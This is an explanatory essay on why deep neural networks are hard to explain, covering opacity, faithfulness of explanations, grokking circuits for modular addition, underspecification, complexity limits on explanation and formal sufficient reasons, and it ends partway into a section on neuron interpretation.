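# Why deep learning systems are hard to explain, and what explainability methods can and cannot deliver

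## What it means to explain a neural network's output

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a great many multiplications and additions. The input numbers may represent the pixels of a medical scan, the entries on a loan application or the words of a question, and the output numbers represent an answer. Deep learning means building neural networks with many successive stages of calculation, and it underlies today's image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the rule by which it reaches its answers. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), who also use the term "interpretability", try to work out afterwards what the resulting program does and why. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026)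 start by acknowledging that nobody fundamentally understands why AI models produce the outputs they do.

### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which is a small calculation. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds the products and another fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged.

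Suppose a neuron has the weights 2, −1.5 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.6. If it receives the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the total is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.1, so it outputs 1.1. If the inputs are instead 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.2 − 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −1.4, so it outputs 0. The number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. Without the final function, which replaces negative totals with 0, any stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the combined effect of several inputs would always be the sum of their separate effects.

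A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. The usual teaching example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes in the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image and passes them through two layers of 16 neurons each, then a last layer of ten neurons, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest activation. The network has 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 numbers in all.

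A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, uses much the same ingredients. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers and outputs a score for every token that could come next. The main addition is attention, a type of layer that computes from the text how much each earlier token should contribute to the current one. Attention also consists of multiplication, addition and a simple function. Language models are also larger. Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, put current systems at hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters (weights and biases).

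Anyone who has the file can print every weight, record every activation and repeat the arithmetic that led from a particular image to the answer "7". In one sense that arithmetic is a complete explanation, but a person can't tell from reading 13,002 numbers why the network answered 7 rather than 1. The weights are hard to interpret even in a network this small. When the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown drew the weights of the first layer after the pixels as pictures, they looked "almost random", with some loose patterns but none of the little edges that later layers might be expected to assemble into strokes and loops. A person can still test a particular guess, for example by rubbing out the bar of the 7 and running the network again.

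Language models present the same difficulty with far more numbers. In announcing a recent method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its own model, Claude, turns input words into output words through long lists of activations that people cannot easily decode.

### Where the opacity comes from

A woman whose loan application is rejected may be unable to find out why. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguished three possible reasons. The lender may keep its model secret to protect it from competitors or from applicants who would game it. The applicant may lack the training to read code and statistics. Or the model may be hard for anyone to interpret, because it combines thousands of inputs in ways that match no step of ordinary reasoning.

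The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure rules and outside auditors address secrecy, and education or expert help addresses a lack of training. These remedies do little about the nature of large learned models. Several developers publish the full weights of their language models, but a specialist who downloads one is still in the same position as the person looking at the digit network. Explainability research concerns this last condition, in which people can inspect a system's parts but cannot say why it produces its outputs. From here on, "opacity" refers only to this condition.

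### One word, several requests

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know what caused one output, what general rule the model follows, why the answer is true, or whether to trust it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a case in which these questions have different answers. Caruana and colleagues had described a model that predicted pneumonia patients' probability of death and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma than to other patients.

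A doctor might ask why an asthmatic patient has such a low risk score. One correct answer is that the asthma entry in the patient's record lowered it. More generally, the model lowers the predicted risk of asthmatic patients as a group. These predictions tended to be true because doctors had been treating asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. Inspecting the model would not reveal this fact about medical care. Whether the doctor should trust the score depends on how it is used. If a hospital used the scores to decide who gets urgent attention, asthmatic patients would lose the treatment that had kept them alive, and the predictions would stop being true.

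Most explanation methods address the cause of a single output, and some address the general rule. Knowing why an answer is true, or whether to rely on it, usually takes facts from outside the model. Lipton argues that if trust means only confidence that a model will be accurate, a good record on new cases is enough and no explanation is needed. He suspects that people ask for explanations when they care about something accuracy doesn't measure, such as legality, fairness or how the model will behave once conditions change. Practitioners want explanations for different reasons, and those whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named data patterns, trust and debugging far more often than compliance with regulations.

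The claim that a method "explains" a network is too vague to check until someone states what a person can correctly infer or do with the explanation that they could not without it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Many explanations come from a separate procedure run on a model after training. These post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model because the procedure is separate from it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

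They invent an example to show how much the two can differ. A program highlights words in a text, supposedly to show which ones mattered most to a model's answer. The program highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers find highlighted nouns sensible and accept the answer, but highlighted commas make them suspicious. They therefore make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though every highlight is designed to be false about what mattered to the model.

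These readers can now tell a likely right answer from a likely wrong one, but they cannot say which words the model relied on, though they believe they can. That mistake would be harmless for some purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model made the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse for that judge than no explanation.

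Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model's behaviour. They cannot rely on people's judgement of whether it looks right, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. In one test, researchers delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's answer changes. In another, they show people the input and the explanation but not the output, and ask them to predict the output. If the explanation is itself a small model, researchers can measure how often its outputs match those of the original model, a score known as fidelity.

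None of these tests is conclusive. Fidelity, for instance, is evidence about the model's reasoning only if we assume that two systems with the same answers reached them in the same way, which is doubtful. A child doing long multiplication and a child reading from a printed table will give identical products. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation is an approximation that leaves information out. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. This seems right, but it means that whoever offers an explanation has to say where it holds.

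### What would count as transparent

The alternative to explaining an opaque model afterwards is to use one that people can understand directly. Lipton found that writers mean at least three different things when they call a model transparent.

Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Even the digit network fails this test, because a single image would take 36 hours at one multiplication every ten seconds, and the person would still not know why the network gave its answer. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as a decision tree branch for "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, which is a single weighted sum, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique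 solution, but deep learning has no such general guarantee.

Lipton used these senses to dispute the common belief that simple types of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. A rule list with thousands of lines, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The weights in a linear model can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs that indicate old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

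*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by this scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, treats the senses as successive levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, under which a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, if a lender published a formula with four inputs labelled only A, B, C and D, anyone could calculate the result by hand in a minute without knowing what any of the terms meant.

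### The families of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is one whose designers constrain it, before or during training, so that people can directly follow how it computes its output. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models wherever feasible, but they note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. The table lists the main families of methods. An input feature is one piece of the model's input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. An internal feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations.

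| Family | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A model, one input and often a baseline (a reference input for comparison) | A score for each input feature's contribution to that output |
| Surrogate model | A model's answers to many inputs | A simpler model that imitates those answers |
| Counterfactual explanation | A model, one input and a different desired output | The smallest change to the input that would have produced the desired output |
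| Explanation by example | The activations for one input and for a store of known cases | The known cases with the most similar activations |
| Data attribution | A model, its training examples and one output | A score for each training example's influence on that output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a great many inputs | A large dictionary of internal features, a few of which combine to rebuild any one set of activations |
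| Circuit tracing | A model, or a more readable replacement for it, and one input | A graph of which internal features contributed to which others, and to the output |
| Text description of activations | The activations at one point in a language model | A few phrases of ordinary language |
| Chain of thought | A question to a language model | The intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer |
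| Inherently interpretable model | Training data and a limit on the model's form | A model that serves as its own explanation |

These families of methods overlap. One well-known technique fits a small linear model to a network's behaviour around a single input and then uses that model's weights as scores, so it is both a surrogate and a feature attribution. Some families also produce output that needs interpreting before a person can use it. A sparse autoencoder, for example, produces a dictionary of unnamed entries, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate each entry most strongly and guess what they have in common.

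Data attribution traces an output to training examples, whereas most other methods examine the input or the activations. Knowing that a wrong answer came from a particular batch of bad documents would be valuable. Tan and Liu doubt that anyone can compute such attributions properly for very large models, because examples act together, their order matters, and later training can overwrite the effect of earlier examples.

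Text descriptions of activations are the newest of these families and perhaps the easiest to read too much into, because they are written in fluent English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One copy receives the activations and writes a short description. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a successful rebuild shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, and that such a description could still be false about them.

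*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which falsifying one claim in each description barely affected how well the description could be matched to its activations. A stand-in monitoring model had to pick out the right activations from among eight decoys, and it succeeded at a rate of 0.949 with the falsified descriptions and 0.950 with the originals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not base their main findings only on how well activations could be rebuilt from descriptions. In one case they edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", altered the model's activations to match, and found that the model ended its line on "mouse" about half the time.

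## How training produces a program that nobody wrote

A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and its first outputs are useless. The finished network is hard to explain in large part because of how training changes those numbers.

### Gradient descent

The standard training method, gradient descent, repeats four steps. A training program gives the network an example with a known answer. It measures how far the network's output is from that answer as a single number, the loss. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Finally, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

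The neuron described earlier has weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.6, and it outputs 1.1 for the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. If the right answer is 1.5, the output is 0.4 too low, and the squared error, a common measure of loss, is 0.16. The first weight has the largest input, so changing it affects the output more than an equal change to either of the other weights. Calculus shows that the slopes of the loss are −0.72, −0.16 and −0.40 for the weights and −0.80 for the bias. If the program subtracts a tenth of its slope from each number, the weights become 2.072, −1.484 and 0.44 and the bias becomes −0.52. The neuron then outputs 1.268, and the loss falls to about 0.054.

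In a network with many layers, the program calculates the slopes backwards from the output, because an early weight affects the output only through the layers after it. It usually averages the slopes over many examples before each move, and it may make thousands or millions of moves.

These changes depend only on the loss. If two settings of the weights give the same loss, the procedure does not favour the one that a person could follow, and there are often a great many such settings. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave an example from attention layers, which contain two tables of weights that affect the output only through their product. Doubling every number in one table and halving every number in the other leaves the output unchanged, so the individual numbers mean little on their own.

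Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. This favours small weights, which may or may not be easy to interpret.

### A network that adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

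The network was a small transformer, the attention-based type of network that underlies most language models. It had one attention layer followed by 512 neurons. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it had about 227,000 weights and biases.

The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still did badly on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. In these experiments it happened only with weight decay or a similar restraint.

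The trained network added by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle *w* is 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, so adding 1 to *a* moves the point *k* 113ths of a full turn.
2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these coordinates together to find the angle for the sum. They use two identities from school trigonometry: cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
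3. For every possible answer *c*, the output stage computes cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

Using only one value of *k* would leave very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. When *k* is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. When *k* is 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right one.

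### How the researchers confirmed the method

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues analysed the table that converts numbers into activations with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them.

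They then checked whether the waves combined as the trigonometry requires. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activations along those directions closely matched the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

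A formula can fit activations well without describing what matters to the output, so the researchers also replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss greatly, while removing everything else cut it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing. This is strong evidence that the explanation is faithful, because someone who had it could predict which deletions would harm the network and which would not.

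Knowing the method also let the researchers see that the network was learning it before its answers on new pairs improved. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss on both training pairs and new pairs stayed nearly flat. Over this period, removing the five frequencies from the scores hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, so the network was coming to depend on the trigonometric method. Performance on new pairs suddenly improved later, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

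Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort". No count of the hours exists, but Nanda announced the first results in *Interlude* a few months after leaving Anthropic, and he spent part of that time on holiday. The full paper had five authors. The task was also unusually well suited to analysis, because every input has a single right answer and mathematicians already understood its structure. A language model with 227 billion parameters would be a million times larger than the network they studied, and nobody has a formula for most of what it does.

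### The same answers by different methods

When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, all four used the trigonometric method, each with its own three or four frequencies. But transformers do not always use this method to add, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* when they trained networks to add modulo 59.

An ordinary transformer again added angles, a method called the Clock. Another version had constant attention, so its attention layer could no longer help to multiply the coordinates. It used a method called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

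On a twelve-hour dial, for example, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 11 and 7 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9 through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but the midpoint of both is the exact centre, where all the lines cross.

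The researchers used this weakness to test their account. When they kept only one of the circles, the constant-attention network failed at particular distances between the two numbers, as the Pizza method predicts, and its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because the circles have different weak spots. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

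Both complete networks answered all 3,481 questions correctly, so you could not tell from the answers which network used which method. Training also produced other methods. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or looping curves, and the researchers left those methods for later study.

The network's design influenced which method emerged. As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention from zero to its normal level, networks with circles switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, a 2026 preprint, proposes steering this process by limiting the sizes of activations, or by forcing a network to combine two numbers without regard to their order, in the expectation that the network will then skip the memorisation phase.

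Other recent work suggests that some apparent opacity comes from the analyst's choice of tools. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use nearly every frequency, which researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. If each number is written as a power of the same base, multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform suited to these exponents, the network that multiplied modulo 113 also showed a few clear frequencies. This is encouraging, but it depended on knowing which mathematics to try, and nobody knows the equivalent transform for a network that summarises legal documents.

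### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks that add numbers by different methods may be interchangeable if they only ever receive numbers they were tested on. Most systems must handle inputs that nobody has tested. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out test data, which resembles the training examples but is not used in training.

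A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. Early case numbers show how fast infections are growing, but that speed depends on both the rate of transmission and how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten days of infectiousness gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.45 with four days. The early data therefore can't show which case is correct, even though the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 12% in the second.

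To look for the same problem in deep learning, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. Even on the standard test, two networks with nearly identical scores gave different answers for 16% of the images on average.

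D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in other kinds of system. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to decide which person a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but some versions relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

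Another set of models predicted kidney injury from hospital records. Two of them differed only in their random seed. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day, both models changed many of their decisions, but mostly different ones. A hospital choosing between them could not have predicted this from their test scores.

These systems are now old, but it is not clear that larger models avoid the problem. A much bigger image classifier in the same study also varied far more on some distorted images than on the standard test. Tan and Liu note, citing earlier research rather than new measurements, that large models trained on the same data can develop different internal representations if the starting weights or the order of the data changes. The direct remedy is to test for the specific behaviour that matters, such as accuracy with a new brand of camera, but this works only for conditions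 that someone thinks to test.

### Are human experts any more transparent?

People rely on doctors and judges whose reasoning they cannot trace. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics may hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, also suggests that people think they understand human decision-making better than they do.

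A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but like explanations of a network's decisions, those reasons are produced after the fact and can be plausible without describing how the doctor actually reached the diagnosis. Anyone who rejects a network solely because its decisions can't be traced would have to reject many experts too.

The comparison does not settle whether demands for more transparent AI are misguided. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument against these demands in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful. If two hospitals keep equally poor records, it does not follow that neither should improve them, especially if one could do so cheaply. Researchers can also inspect networks in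 ways they cannot inspect people. Nanda's team, for example, could delete one frequency and rerun all 12,769 sums.

The first premise has a weakness too. People can't see inside a colleague's head, but they know from long experience how human abilities carry over from one situation to another. Someone who can name the animal in a sharp photograph can usually name it in a rather blurry one. The 50 image classifiers show that no such assumption is safe for networks, even those with the same design, training data and test score.

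Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations. Scale is a further reason for such standards. A doctor's odd habit affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague with different habits may notice it. If a health service installs the same network in every clinic, any quirk in it will affect patients everywhere, and a second opinion from another clinic's copy will repeat the mistake.

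## Why an explanation cannot always be both short and complete

Nanda and colleagues used a few trigonometric formulas to describe how a network answers 12,769 sums. Better tools might yield similarly short descriptions of other networks. But some limits on explanation come from the task a model performs, and no tool could remove them.

### Most rules have no short description

Suppose a lender decides yes or no from a form with twenty boxes, each either ticked or blank. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to fill in the form. A lending rule assigns a yes or no to each, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible rules.

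There are far fewer short descriptions than rules. Two descriptions are one bit long (0 and 1), four are two bits long, and the number doubles with each added bit. Fewer than one rule in a thousand can therefore have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of answers. Most rules need about a million bits, or roughly 150,000 characters of text, whatever language the writer and reader agree on beforehand.

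This counting argument proves little about neural networks, because training does not pick rules at random. The rule "Approve anyone who ticks at least eleven boxes" decides all 1,048,576 cases in one sentence. A network's size also limits which rules it can follow. The digit network's 13,002 parameters would fill about 208,000 bits at 16 bits each, so a network of that size could not follow most of the possible lending rules. Whether a short explanation can be complete depends on how much structure there is in the rules that networks learn, and we cannot find that out by counting possible rules.

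### The length of the shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures the structure of a text by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, even though the resulting text is two million characters long. For a text with no pattern, the shortest program is about as long as the text, because it has to contain the text. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and someone who finds a short program usually can't prove that there isn't a shorter one.

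The same measure applies to models. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation with no errors must be at least as complex as the model. This is nearly true by definition, since an explanation that reproduces every output is itself a program for the model. A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, but it can still be good if it is wrong only on a few inputs that nobody cares about. A large network may also compute something simple enough to explain briefly, as the addition network did with its roughly 227,000 parameters.

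### A trade-off between accuracy and explanation length

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, a preprint by Suzuki and Wang (May 2026), connects the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Its theorem covers explanations of any kind, while some other impossibility results concern only feature attribution.

They measure performance by perplexity, which is one divided by the probability that the model gave to the right output. If the model gave it a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and its logarithm in base 2 is 3 bits. A better model has a lower perplexity. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as accurately as anyone likes, the probability of every output that the model might give. The theorem is an inequality between averages, all in bits:

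log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right output, given the input

The full version also has a logarithmic term and a constant, which matter little when the other quantities are large. "Complexity given the input" means the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input.

The proof uses the explanation to reconstruct the right output. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the probability of every possible output. They can then use a standard code that gives likely outputs short labels and unlikely outputs long ones, so the label for the right output is about as long as its log perplexity. Because the explanation and the label together are enough to reproduce the right output, their combined length can't be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces it.

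Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's average log perplexity is 2,000 bits. Completely faithful explanations must then average about 8,000 bits, or roughly 200 words.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. Giving up any one removes the conflict. If the task is to copy the input, a perfect model has a one-line explanation. A simple surrogate model can be its own explanation, but it will do worse on a complex task. The file of weights is a completely faithful explanation of a good model, but nobody could read it. Even a small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, and a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. For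 most uses of large models, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem matters only if the task is complex in the required sense, and nobody can measure that complexity. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that real tasks such as writing text are complex enough. As evidence, they note that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program writes it well.

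Variety in the right answers does not make a task complex in this sense. If a question has a thousand equally good answers, even the best model has to spread its probability over them, so its perplexity already reflects the variety. The theorem requires a long explanation only when the input largely determines the output but no short program can compute the output from the input. Suzuki and Wang prove that such cases exist with an artificial example in which the right output is always the same long, patternless string. A perfect model of this task is completely predictable, but any complete explanation of it has to contain the string.

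The bound is also lower than the phrase "fundamental limitation" suggests. A program can always produce an output by having the output written into it, so the complexity of an output is never much more than its length. The theorem therefore can't require an explanation much longer than 500 words for a 500-word answer, and it requires essentially nothing for a lender's yes or no. Treating a million answers as one long output could give a higher bound for an explanation of the whole model, but that bound would depend on how much structure the answers share, which the counting argument could not settle.

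The theorem does not cover approximate explanations, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. It covers explanations of a model's behaviour on a single input only if they reproduce the probability of every possible output, which is more than a person asking why a model gave one answer usually needs. Suzuki and Wang want AI governance to assume that explanations are always incomplete. This is a sensible working assumption for chatbots, but the theorem does not justify it for a model that approves or rejects loans.

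### Short reasons that are exactly true

An incomplete explanation can still be accurate. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. One author learns that the model rejected her paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point, and that nothing else about the paper could have changed the result. This is a sufficient reason, meaning a set of input features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. It leaves out most of what the model does, but it is true of every paper with those two features.

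Short sufficient reasons also depend on structure. Suppose the rule on twenty boxes is random. For five boxes not to matter to a particular applicant, all 32 ways of filling them in would have to give the same answer. The chance that the applicant has even one such set of five is less than one in 100,000.

Even when a short reason exists, someone has to find it. This is easy for a linear model. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for a clean credit record and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant with all four has 10 points. Her job and home are a sufficient reason, because they give her 7 points regardless of her credit record and savings, and no single item would be enough. The smallest change that would lead to a rejection, which is the basis of a counterfactual explanation, also involves two items. If she lost her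 job, she would still have 6 points, but if she lost her home as well, she would have 3. A computer can find both answers by ranking the items by points and working down from the top.

Neural networks are much harder because their neurons can act as logic gates. A neuron with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Networks can therefore compute any logical formula, so questions about networks include some of the hardest known questions about formulas.

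Barceló and colleagues compared networks with linear models and with decision diagrams, which include decision trees. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are standard classes of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question about a model with yes-or-no inputs | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
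|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Hard (#P-complete) | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) |

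These results mostly support the common view that networks are harder to explain than simpler models. The exception is the last question, where exact counting is as hard for linear models as for networks, although a computer can quickly find a good approximation for a linear model. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further unproved assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

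Computing time is only a rough guide to whether people can understand a model. A computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for the output of a linear model with 10,000 inputs, but that reason might list 900 inputs. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

### Finding guaranteed reasons in practice

The results for neural networks concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable for the networks people train in practice. Researchers in formal explanation, who look for reasons they can prove sufficient, also make the problem easier in two ways.

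One option is to settle for a minimal reason, which loses its guarantee if any feature is removed, instead of finding the smallest reason. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic method. A computer starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and tries freeing the features one at a time. Each time, a verifier, which is a program that proves facts about networks, checks whether the output could now change. If it could, the computer fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free.

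The result depends on the order in which the computer frees the items. If it frees the loan applicant's job first, the other three items still give her 6 points, so the job can stay free. She then needs all three of the others, so her home, credit record and savings form a minimal reason with three items, even though a reason with two items exists.

The other way is to limit how far the free features can move. For images, the verifier usually checks only slight changes in brightness. Each check is still hard in the worst case, and an image may need hundreds of them.

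Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, sped this up by freeing many pixels together. Their method calculates a cautious upper limit on how much each pixel could move the network's scores, then frees a group only if the sum of its limits is too small to change the answer. It adds the limits because pixels that can be freed separately cannot always be freed together, just as the loan applicant could lose either her job or her home but not both. It then recalculates the limits for the remaining pixels and repeats. Because the limits are cautious, the resulting reason is always sufficient but may include pixels that it doesn't need.

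On one network that recognises traffic signs, the method took 7.4 seconds per image on average and returned reasons with 322 features. The best earlier method took 185 seconds and returned reasons with 338 features. On a simpler traffic-sign network, the new method was also faster, by about ten times, but its reasons were longer, at 333 features compared with 313. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, adding a final stage of exact checking shortened the average reason to about 114 of the 784 pixels, in 34 seconds.

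Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on small colour photographs. Exact methods alone could not handle that network, even though it is tiny compared with a language model.

If the 114 pixels in the explanation for a handwritten 7 stay the same, no slight change to the other 670 will alter the network's answer. In these tests, "slight" meant a change of at most 0.05 on a scale that normally runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. This guarantee would not cover a smudge, and the list of pixels does not show whether the network responded to the bar of the 7, its slope or something else.

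## What neurons represent, and the dispute over how tangled they are

To find out what a network responds to in an image, researchers have to look at the neurons between the image and the answer. For a while they hoped to interpret each neuron on its own.

### Reading a network neuron by neuron

Suppose one neuron in an image classifier is active only for wheels, another only for windows, and a third, in the next layer, only when wheels appear below windows. Anyone who knew this could see from the weights between them how the network detects cars. There is some reason to expect networks to work this way. A layer applies its simple function to each neuron separately, so a single neuron is a convenient place to represent a feature that has to switch on and off independently of others.

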